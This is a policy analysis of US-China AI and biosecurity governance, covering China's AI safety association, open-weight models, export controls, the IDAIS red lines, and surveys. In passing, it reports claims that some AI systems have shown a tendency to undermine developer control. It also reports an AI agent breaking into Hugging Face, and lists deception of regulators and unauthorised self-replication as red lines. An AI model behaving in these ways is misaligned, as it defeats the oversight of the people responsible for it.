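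*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the association as a coalition of existing bodies. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and CAICT and CCID, both research bodies under the industry ministry. Tsinghua is at the centre, and the association uses the university's address and telephone number. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council.

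The association's leaders say they have the government's support. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish the association's exact relationship with the government. As of June 2025, the association's main job was to represent China in talks abroad and advise the government at home. It showed few signs of testing models itself, although some of its members do. Canada, France and India also built their institutes from existing organisations, so being a network doesn't by itself make China's unusual.

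The association is a good way for foreign governments to reach Chinese experts who take catastrophic risk seriously. They are unlikely to get commitments through it, because it can't order DeepSeek to run a test or delay a model. Singer and colleagues think China's leadership backs the association mainly to give the country a place in international discussions. In return, the experts may gain influence over domestic rules, particularly through members that already write standards or test models.

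### Why Chinese companies give models away

Releasing a model's weights for free brings a little-known company users and publicity. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said that DeepSeek's success with R1 changed his company's mind about keeping its best model closed. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes him as saying that Americans would not accept an online service run by a Chinese company. If they can run the model on their own computers, they don't have to send the company their data.

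A shortage of chips is another reason to publish a model's weights. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that China has only 5% of American computing power. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity, Scientific American reports. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own computers. It also helps Chinese chipmakers, who can adapt their products to a model when they have its weights.

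Open models give the state independence from foreign suppliers, because government offices, banks and the armed forces can run them offline on secret data and nobody can cut off their access. Open models also spread Chinese influence. Singapore's national AI programme built a model on Alibaba's Qwen, and developers have published more than 100,000 variants of it. Cheung and Wang cite a Chinese law professor, Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt the models to accept Chinese technical standards as well.

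Chinese companies could become more closed for commercial reasons unrelated to safety. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes the long-term prospects of their open-weight business strategies as uncertain. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and the Taipei Times (2026) notes that Alibaba released its third proprietary model in April 2026. Alibaba's managers reportedly wanted more revenue from paid access, while its technical staff wanted to publish the weights in full.

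### The dispute over open weights

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* argues against open weights on the grounds that developers cannot enforce safeguards once a model has been downloaded. Alibaba offers a separate free model, Qwen3Guard, that honest businesses can install to screen questions and answers for harmful content, but criminals will not use it.

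A senior Z.ai engineer told Cheung and Wang that publishing models changes little, because few people have enough computers to use the largest ones in a way that threatens China. This is only partly convincing. At four bits each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fill 1.4 terabytes, the memory of about 18 Nvidia H100 chips, which a customer can rent. Z.ai's smaller GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, which at four bits each fill 160 gigabytes, the memory of two H100s, with some extra needed as working memory. The engineer was also thinking about China's national security, but a terrorist elsewhere might need only one working copy.

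Supporters of openness say it lets outsiders examine models, as foreign testers have done with Chinese ones. It also gives universities and poorer countries tools they could not build themselves, and makes users less dependent on a handful of companies. Open models can help cyber defenders too. A Z.ai model reportedly helped contain the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face.

Outside scrutiny is a weaker reason to publish weights than it seems, because a developer could give them to testers first. Testers who find a serious flaw after publication can warn people, but they can't repair the copies. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also notes that open weights don't necessarily come with the training data, which testers would need to check whether a developer had removed dangerous biology from it. Shared benefit is a stronger reason,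 since a hospital or ministry that can't send its data abroad needs its own copy of the weights.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that developers share more capable models only after showing that they are safe enough, and restrict access when there is a credible threat of misuse. For chat models, this seems better than a general rule for or against openness, because most of their benefit comes from ordinary uses that need no knowledge of dangerous pathogens. But the proposal depends on tests that can show a model is safe, and existing tests of biological uplift are too small and out of date to do that.

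### Signs of second thoughts in Beijing

Chinese scholars have made similar proposals. At a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels of control: registration for basic models, security assessment and export controls for frontier ones, and little or no publication of technology vital to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban the release of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Two legal scholars at Tongji University want a permanent centre to assess the risks of open models.

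Officials have moved more cautiously. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that Beijing did not consider the risk unacceptable. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) quotes Xi's July 2026 speech as encouraging open source, but CIGI's *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?* notes that the speech did not explicitly commit China to open models. That month, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limits on the most advanced models. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* cautions that the report rested on three unnamed sources and that the limits might never take effect.

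On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the draft covers models trained on "important data" that also have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Shivam describes the data and the technical thresholds as separate grounds for control, and adds a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. If the Straits Times' account is right, a company could avoid the controls by leaving sensitive Chinese data out of training. The ministries invited comments until 15 November.

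In proposing export controls on AI technology, China's commerce ministry said it wanted to keep AI under human control and dangerous tools away from "non-state actors". The draft's exceptions fit poorly with that aim, because a terrorist would most easily obtain a Chinese model through an open-source release. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and that exports involving open-source development would get automatic licences once the exporter had registered.

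Fear of losing technology explains more of the draft. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies already have to register before selling a listed technology abroad, licensing it to foreigners or coming under foreign control, which are mainly business deals. Officials at the earlier meetings also suggested treating leaks and theft of AI technology as national security offences. In July, a contributor to DigiChina's forum was unsure whether such talk came from concern about safety or about leaks, and the draft suggests that leaks are the greater concern.

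Registration would still give Beijing a record of advanced models before they leave the country, and a way to hold one back. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it can stop models from leaving, even though it isn't doing so now. The size threshold would be a poor filter for biology, because BioMap's protein model is a twentieth of the proposed size and a small model trained on the right data may be more useful to an expert than a huge general one.

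## Unofficial dialogues and surveys

Several of the scientists and company founders who advise Beijing on AI also discuss its dangers with foreign experts. Diplomats call these meetings Track II dialogue because the participants don't formally represent their governments. The participants can't commit China to anything, so what they sign matters mainly if Chinese officials or companies later act on it.

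### How unofficial talks could help

Experts can agree on what terms mean before officials need to use them, which is useful for a term as broad as *anquan*. If specialists from both countries have already listed the events they mean by "loss of control", negotiators can start from that list.

Unofficial dialogues can also produce drafts. The official AI talks in September 2026 were too short to cover specifics, and a government that proposes a detailed text may seem to be offering a concession. Diplomats can borrow from an unofficial draft or easily disown it.

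Personal contact could also help in a crisis. After an accident with an AI agent, an engineer might trust a foreign scientist he has known for years more readily than an embassy. This is the least certain benefit, because a Chinese expert might need permission to respond, and there seems to be no public example of such contact helping in an AI incident.

The usual precedent for these dialogues is the Pugwash conferences, which brought Western and Soviet scientists together from 1957. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits them with influencing several nuclear treaties and the conventions banning chemical and biological weapons. Noema's publisher, the Berggruen Institute, co-hosted one of the AI dialogues, so it has a reason to favor the comparison. Pugwash also had an advantage over the AI talks because some of its scientists had worked on nuclear weapons and advised their governments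 about them, whereas private companies build most frontier AI.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known AI dialogue series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which has produced four statements. The table draws on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

| Meeting | What the signatories asked for | Some of the Chinese signatories |
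|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and policy to prevent unacceptable risks | Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University; Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines | Yao, Zhang and Zeng; Fu Ying; Xue Lan; Zhang Peng, head of Zhipu AI; Li Hang of ByteDance |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements, safety guarantees from developers, research on verification | Yao, Zeng, Fu and Xue; Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist |
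| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety tests, verifiable red lines, AI that is safe by design | Yao, Zhang, Fu and Xue; Wei Kai of the state think tank CAICT; Zhu Yibo, co-founder of the developer StepFun |

Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent Western AI scientists, signed all four statements, and Geoffrey Hinton signed the last three. None of the signatories is identified as working for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The organisers planned a fifth meeting for early 2026, but no statement from it appears to be public.

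The signatories in Beijing were the most specific. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they wanted to rule out any AI system that does the following:

- **Replication or improvement:** it can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- **Power seeking:** it acts to increase its power and influence "unduly".
- **Weapons:** it substantially increases people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violates the biological or chemical weapons convention.
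- **Cyberattacks:** it can carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** it can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

These lines are hard to apply because nobody has defined "unduly" or "substantially", and the trials of biological uplift are too small and dated to show whether a current model has crossed the weapons line. Under the signatories' proposals, developers would have to demonstrate that a model was safe, and governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds. Countries whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets. The signatories also asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

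At the Venice meeting, IDAIS participants turned to enforcement. Their *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposes an international body that could set verification standards. It also calls for developers to show their own country's authorities that their systems won't cross the red lines. By the Shanghai meeting, the signatories thought some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' control.

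Zhipu is a useful test of whether signing these statements affects what a company does, because its chief executive signed in Beijing and its chief scientist signed in Venice. By June 2026, the company had still not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. It delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August 2026, which suggests some concern about cyberattacks, but there is no evidence that the dialogues caused the delay.

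### Levels in place of a line

In September 2026 a think tank tied to China's state security ministry proposed that countries agree on shared terms for AI risks and on levels of response, instead of a fixed red line. In an invented example, if an AI agent entered one foreign computer without permission, the lowest level of response would apply and engineers would exchange records. If the agent reached a power grid, the leaders of the two countries would speak.

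A scheme like this has practical advantages over the Beijing list. Two governments may never agree that a model has crossed a line, particularly if one would then have to shut it down, but they could agree that an incident warrants a phone call. The scheme would also suit the planned incident channel, which still lacks a public threshold. But every level might lead only to consultation, so that no finding would ever require a developer to stop.

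The think tank's affiliation with the ministry suggests that officials may hear its ideas and that the ministry probably didn't strongly object to publication. The affiliation doesn't make the proposal government policy, since the ministry is an intelligence service and neither regulates AI companies nor leads the talks with Washington. Foreign experts who meet the think tank's staff should assume that what they say could reach the ministry, but that doesn't make the proposal insincere.

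### The Singapore Consensus

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out what more than 100 contributors from 13 countries think safety researchers should study. It grew out of a meeting that Singapore's government convened in May 2026. Five of the 14 steering committee members come from Chinese institutions: Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Brian Tse of Concordia AI.

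The consensus is about research, where agreement is easier because it binds nobody and, except where sensitive intellectual property is involved, reveals few secrets. In biology, the contributors want practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, studies of how much models help would-be attackers, shared filters to keep weapons-related material out of training data, and wider screening of DNA orders. For open-weight models, they want developers to retrain a model for harm before release to see the worst it could do. They also want methods of removing dangerous knowledge that users can't easily undo with more training.

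That last group of priorities directly concerns Chinese developers. Staff of Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group contributed, as did people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all as individuals. The list includes no one from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai or the US government, although British, Japanese, South Korean and Indian officials took part. The contributors concede that research alone won't be enough, since existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents if developers had had stronger reasons to use them.

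### The Tianjin guidelines

In biology, the unofficial text that has spread furthest is a code of conduct for scientists. According to Tianjin University, China proposed a model code to members of the Biological Weapons Convention in 2015, and a working paper followed in 2016. The university then reworked the code with the American Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) also lists two other models, ethical guidelines for chemists and the academies' 2005 biosecurity statement.

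The InterAcademy Partnership's *How to prevent misuse of bioscience research?* describes the drafters' "close liaison" with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry during the workshops of 2019 and 2020.

The ten principles cover ethics, law, responsible research, respect for research participants, management of the research process, training, publication, public engagement, the role of institutions and international cooperation. Under those most relevant to pandemic risk, scientists should assess the potential for misuse throughout a project and again before publishing. The guidelines contain no list of banned experiments and no penalties, so each institution has to write its own rules.

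Six officers of the InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the guidelines on 7 July 2021 by signing its *Certificate of Endorsement* (2021). The endorsement came from the network's leadership and doesn't show that each of its more than 140 member academies adopted the text. That September, China's UN ambassador sent the guidelines to the Secretary-General on his government's instructions, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2021). South China Morning Post's *China proposes global code of conduct* reports that a senior Chinese diplomat also presented them at a symposium in Geneva.

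This is good evidence that diplomats used the guidelines, but it shows little about whether scientists did. There appears to be no public count of the laboratories that changed their rules because of them. The InterAcademy Partnership urged the convention's members to endorse the guidelines in *Biological Weapons Convention should endorse Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, but in 2026 the United States still wanted to delete even a reference to them. Americans had helped draft the guidelines, but the later rivalry with China still affected how the United States treated them.

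### A joint statement on biosecurity

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association held a dialogue in Beijing in November 2025. Afterwards the two co-chairs, Jaime Yassif and Dai Huaicheng, signed a statement with seven calls, which NTI published:

1. Make it a shared priority to stop non-state actors from misusing biology.
2. Assess new biological risks jointly, including those that involve AI.
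3. Invest in biosecurity, including technical guardrails for AI tools used in biology.
4. Pursue mandatory screening of DNA and RNA orders and of customers, in line with each country's laws.
5. Help experts to write joint standards for overseeing dual-use research.
6. Develop national and international frameworks against mirror life, which should never be created.
7. Keep training new biosecurity specialists through exchanges, workshops and further dialogues.

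Mirror life means organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Nobody has made such an organism, but scientists fear that immune systems and natural predators would fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread unchecked through people, animals and plants.

A ban on mirror life should be among the easier agreements for rivals to keep, because no country would lose an existing product or weapon, and a country that released such an organism could not protect its own people. A promise from China would still be useful, because Chinese chemists are among the leaders in making mirror-image enzymes, and that work could one day help someone build a whole cell.

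The call for mandatory screening is more informative about Chinese thinking because the head of a Chinese arms control body has publicly asked for a requirement that China does not have. The clause about domestic laws would let China use its own database and customer lists, which removes one of the main Chinese objections to American rules. None of the seven calls mentions state weapons programmes, inspections or the origin of Covid-19.

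### What Chinese researchers and students think

If Chinese AI researchers in general shared the signatories' fears, their government would hear the same warning from many of them. The best available survey of these researchers, *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023), polled 1,032 people in mid-2021, before ChatGPT. About 300 worked in AI, and 63 of the whole sample held honours from Chinese scientific bodies. Anyone could answer online, and Zeng and Sun shared the link with their own WeChat contacts, so people already interested in the subject were probably more likely to respond.

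The main evidence on educated young people comes from Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, who questioned students at China's two leading universities.

| | Zeng and Sun, 2021 | Corvino and Li, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 1,032 people, self-selected | 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities |
| Question on catastrophe | Does strong AI pose existential risks to humans? | How worried are you that AI could eventually threaten the human race? |
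| Result | 68.4% yes; 72.1% of those with honours | 17.3% agreed that it could; 63.7% disagreed |
| Other views | 77.1% thought strong AI should be developed | 80% thought AI would do more good than harm |

The results are less contradictory than they look. Zeng and Sun asked about "strong AI", meaning systems at or above human level in everything, and many of their respondents did not expect it before 2050. Someone could think strong AI poses an existential risk without worrying about it today. The two surveys also questioned different people three years apart, so the lower figure doesn't show that concern fell.

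About 35% of the students supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on large AI systems, while 43% opposed one. Roughly 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 85% wanted the Chinese government to regulate AI.

The students may not have answered candidly, because the last two answers match official policy and students had to supply a WeChat ID to be paid. Corvino and Li point out that support for regulation is also high in the United States, so fear isn't needed to explain it. The students also chose surveillance and loss of privacy as their leading concern about AI, which is an awkward answer in China and suggests that many of them answered fairly freely. Candour may be harder to judge in future surveys. Xi has now warned about loss of control himself, so a rise in concern about it could reflect either real worry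 or greater awareness of the approved answer.

There appears to be no representative survey of the wider Chinese public on catastrophic AI risk. Surveys on AI in general find great optimism. According to Asterisk's *China’s Last Bus*, Stanford's 2026 index shows that more than 85% of Chinese respondents consider AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. In a University College London survey reported in South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs* (2026), fewer than 10% of Chinese respondents had that worry. But a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still think it carries a small chance of disaster. *China’s Last Bus* adds that people who remember the mass layoffs of the 1990s may embrace AI because they fear being left behind.

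### Can anyone trace a statement into policy?

In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang Ya-Qin claims that many governments, including China's, have drawn on the IDAIS statements when making policy. However, he names no regulation, and he helped found the series. The organisers' own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, reports that senior Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement, though they may only have been polite.

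The most promising sign that unofficial dialogues have influenced Chinese policy is in emergency planning. The Venice signatories asked for emergency preparedness in September 2024, Xi called for AI emergency planning in April 2025, and China's standards committee TC260 issued emergency guidelines in September 2025. Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan signed in Venice and are also leading figures in China's AI safety association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that this group may have influenced a speech by Xi. However, Chinese ministries write emergency plans for almost everything, and TC260 left loss of control, the signatories' main fear, out of its guidelines.

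Similar wording is weak evidence of influence unless dates show who used it first. Tsinghua CISS presents "AI safety is a global public good" as China's position, and the Venice signatories used almost the same phrase, but either side could have borrowed it from the other or from somebody else. Chinese officials spoke about human control before the dialogues began. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of encouraging statements compiled by the American non-profit MIRI, quotes China's UN ambassador warning in July 2023 that AI could become a "runaway wild horse". The first dialogue took place three months later, shortly after Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative came out.

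CAICT is a useful test because Wei Kai, who directs its AI institute, signed the Shanghai statement on deception and loss of control in July 2025. Four months later CAICT still ranked loss of control fairly low, but in February 2026 it added both dangers to its safety benchmark. Wei may have pushed for the change, but foreign research and CAICT's own tests could also explain it.

The history of the Tianjin guidelines is much better documented. The Chinese government proposed the code, scientists improved it and gave it international standing, and Chinese diplomats then took it back to the UN. Track II can evidently help a government promote an idea it already likes, which is useful, but the guidelines aren't evidence that experts changed Beijing's mind.

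### Talking to people who already agree

Critics can object that such talks attract only people who were already worried, and the membership lists support this objection. At least eight of the 14 people on the Singapore steering committee had signed an IDAIS statement, including four of the five from Chinese institutions. The fifth, Zhou Bowen, had attended the Shanghai meeting. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) describes the Chinese scholars who worry about existential risk as an influential minority, so an American who meets only them could easily overestimate how worried Beijing is.

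Concordia AI adds to this overlap. Its founder sits on the Singapore committee and signed the statement in Shanghai, its staff helped write the consensus, and it publishes much of the English-language analysis of Chinese AI safety. Analysts who treat these as separate signs of Chinese concern are partly counting the same small group several times.

The objection is strongest against the hope that dialogue will persuade people. It matters less for drafting, because specialists who agree on a danger can write a better text than sceptics could, and some of these specialists have access to power. Zhou chairs TC260's safety working group, and Xue advises the State Council. Zeng Yi discussed superintelligence with a commentator from the Communist Party's newspaper in an interview, *Superintelligence development* (2026), which China Daily published with a note that his views were not necessarily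 its own.

The organisers could answer the critics by inviting people with more to lose, such as staff of DeepSeek and OpenAI, military scientists, and the officials who approve models for release. This group would probably agree on a weaker text. But if DeepSeek and OpenAI both promised to test for biological uplift before releasing a model, outsiders could check whether they had done it, whereas a general warning from scientists contains no promise to check.

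## Export controls, biotechnology restrictions and their effects

The Chinese and American governments restrict trade in the chips, data and biological services that the AI and biotechnology industries need, even as scientists from both countries sign joint statements on safety. American chip controls have not stopped the two governments from discussing AI, and China has usually responded to the controls by restricting mineral exports. There is clearer evidence that measures aimed at scientists reduce contact between the two countries.

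### How the chip controls work

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the current controls on 7 October 2022 to limit China's ability to buy advanced chips and make its own for military use. The first rule covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. The American chip designer Nvidia kept selling to China by slowing the connections on its products for that market. A year later the bureau closed this gap by basing its limits mainly on processing power.

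The 2023 rule measured chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The rule's main limit for a single chip was 4,800.

In December 2024 the bureau added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment to its export controls, and extended the controls to more products made outside the United States, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). In January 2025 it set out extra checks for factories that make and package advanced chips to carry out on their customers.

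President Trump loosened the policy in December 2025 by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, more than three times the 2023 limit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, but that Chinese companies had ordered few because China was developing its own chips (The Straits Times).

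### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies can train models on chips they rent in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). The new rule targets both sources.

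Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to a company headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in China or another restricted country. That equals about 750 H100s (12,000,000 / 15,832). The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the rule also covers chips already installed, if a data centre later uses them for such a customer. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

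Enforcement depends on what suppliers know about their customers' customers. If a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need a licence regardless of the final user, but companies based in the United States can report monthly instead.

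By design, the rule still lets Chinese companies rent chips inside the United States and exempts systems that recommend products or videos. It also repeals a Biden-era rule that would have controlled exports of some AI models' weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), although the government had never enforced that rule.

The threshold limits the largest chat models much more than biological design tools. If 758 H100s ran at 40% of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. BioMap's 100-billion-parameter protein model took about 6 × 10²³ operations to train, so a Chinese company could train a model of that size on rented chips in under four weeks without exceeding the threshold.

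### Charges that Chinese companies copy American models

Chip controls do less to preserve an American lead if Chinese developers can distil American models. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but American developers' terms of service forbid customers to build competing models this way.

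In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The White House science adviser later made a similar accusation about Moonshot's Kimi K3. Chinese officials have rejected such accusations as groundless.

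As with its report of Chinese spying, outsiders can't check how Anthropic linked the accounts to the three companies. The numbers also don't show how much any Chinese model gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are a tiny amount of data compared with the trillions of words in a modern training set, but that many good answers could still help with a particular skill, since DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples to pass R1's reasoning skills to smaller models.

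If the charges are right, they weaken the case for relying on chip controls alone. They also raise a safety problem, because a developer can copy a model's abilities without copying its safeguards.

### China's countermeasures

China retaliated against the December 2024 chip rule by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These minerals are used in semiconductors, satellites and weapons. China produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium and about 36% of its mined antimony, according to US government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In April 2025, during the tariff war, China restricted exports of seven rare earth elements.

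This pressure helped bring about a truce in late October 2025, and the following month China suspended the ban for a year. China threatened new countermeasures after the data-centre rule, but a week later it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that China's ordinary licensing rules and its ban on sales to American military users remain in force.

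China has also used biotechnology restrictions as a countermeasure. In March 2025 it banned the American company Illumina from selling gene sequencers in China, and it lifted the ban as part of the truce. The AI export controls it proposed in October 2026 could become another countermeasure, although the draft would affect Chinese developers first.

### Restrictions on biotechnology

The BIOSECURE Act, which President Trump signed in December 2025 as part of a defence law, bars US federal agencies from buying equipment or services from a "biotechnology company of concern", or hiring a contractor that would use such equipment or services on the government's work. An early draft named five companies, including BGI and WuXi AppTec. The final law names none, but it covers biotechnology companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies and requires the White House budget office to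 publish a wider list by 18 December 2026. For companies outside the Pentagon's list, existing contracts are exempt for up to five years.

The law mainly addresses genetic data and dependence on Chinese suppliers, and it sets no requirements for laboratory safety. It could even weaken a compulsory American rule on DNA screening, because a Chinese DNA supplier that had already lost its American customers would have less reason to comply.

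Trump's executive order of May 2025 deals directly with pandemic risk by ending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research in China and other countries of concern. The term covers work that could make a pathogen more harmful or help it spread. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The order stops Americans from funding such experiments, but China can still fund them. American funders also lose the right to demand records that comes with a grant, though that right has proved weak. In 2023, American health officials barred the Wuhan Institute of Virology from federal funding for ten years because it had not handed over documents about research they had helped to fund.

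Both countries also restrict genetic data:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Genomes | Since April 2025, a ban on most deals that give Chinese companies or residents genomic data on more than 100 Americans | Security review before foreigners receive genome data on more than 500 people |
| Samples | Same limits if someone could extract such data from them; no new trials that send Americans' cells to China for genetic engineering | Approval from the National Health Commission to send human samples abroad |
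| Research databases | Chinese institutions barred from the National Institutes of Health's (NIH) controlled-access data | Copies of the data go to the government before foreigners receive them |

These rules cover human genetic data, and the American rule explicitly excludes pathogen data. A government can therefore enforce them strictly and still share the sequence of a new virus. The rules on samples are a bigger problem in an outbreak, because a swab from a patient contains human cells as well as the virus.

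### What is at stake

| Measure | China's share | How analysts count it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | About 30% of those started in 2024 | By the headquarters of the company running the trial (IQVIA, a health data company) |
| Drug licensing | About 31% in 2024, from none in 2019 | Experimental drugs that large companies licensed for at least $50 million up front (DealForma, a deals database) |
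| Gene synthesis | About an eighth in 2023 | Market value in yuan (Zhang) |
| AI computing | About 15% in March 2025, against 75% for the United States | Performance of known AI supercomputers, by location (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*) |

None of these figures measures dangerous capability. Most clinical trials test ordinary medicines, and counting trials gives a small early study the same weight as a large late one. The gene synthesis figure probably understates China's share of the DNA made, because Chinese prices are low.

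The estimate that China has a fifth of America's computing capacity is the least certain of these figures, because the dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity and Chinese owners have become more secretive. DeepSeek's founder told investors that the true figure was a twentieth, but he may have counted differently, and a company raising money for chips has a reason to stress the shortage. Neither figure counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

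American biotechnology companies also depend on Chinese ones. Their trade association surveyed 124 companies in 2024, and 79% had at least one contract or product with a Chinese manufacturer.

### The case for a lead

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that denying China chips for a few years would let democracies build powerful AI more carefully and still stay ahead. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former White House official at the Council on Foreign Relations, said at a council panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates talks. If he is right, a longer American lead might make an agreement easier.

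Some evidence supports this argument. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos would have achieved little if a Chinese company had published an equally capable model the same week. Three months later, Kimi K3 still failed at the most serious browser attacks, so defenders had time to repair software. China's estimated lag of about four to eight months also leaves time for the 30 days of government testing that the US asks for.

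A lead over China results in more precautions only if the leading company uses the extra time for them, and chip controls don't slow that company's American competitors. The controls may also make Chinese model releases more dangerous, because developers that lack the chips to serve many customers have a stronger reason to publish their models' weights.

There is less evidence that restrictions give leverage over safety. According to The Business Times, the truce rested on a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting minerals. The United States has also sold access to the H200 for revenue. No public record shows it offering to relax a chip rule in return for a safety test or an inspection.

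### The case against restrictions

Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to what the two sides had agreed (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry made the same complaint and threatened countermeasures, but also asked for a return to consultation. In these statements, neither ministry threatened to end the AI talks.

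Some American executives also doubt the controls. Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters in August 2025 that his instinct was that the controls don't work, because companies find ways round them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called them a failure that helps Chinese chipmakers, though he wants to sell chips in China. Paul Triolo and the technology executive Alvin Graylin argued in *MIT Technology Review* in January 2025 that the controls feed an arms race and make cooperation on safety harder.

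Investors seemed to think both sides were partly right, and that the rule would hurt Chinese AI companies now but strengthen their domestic suppliers later. The day after the November rule, shares in the developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell by more than 6%, while those in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9%.

The effect on Beijing's willingness to talk is harder to predict. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times that the threat of further controls makes Trump "Xi's best option", since other Americans would be tougher. On this view, restrictions can keep China in talks, at least while it thinks talking might prevent further ones.

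### Restrictions and talks, by date

| American action | What followed |
|---|---|
| House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan, 2 August 2022 | China suspends climate talks and cancels military ones three days later |
| First chip controls, 7 October 2022 | Biden and Xi meet in Bali on 14 November and restart climate talks |
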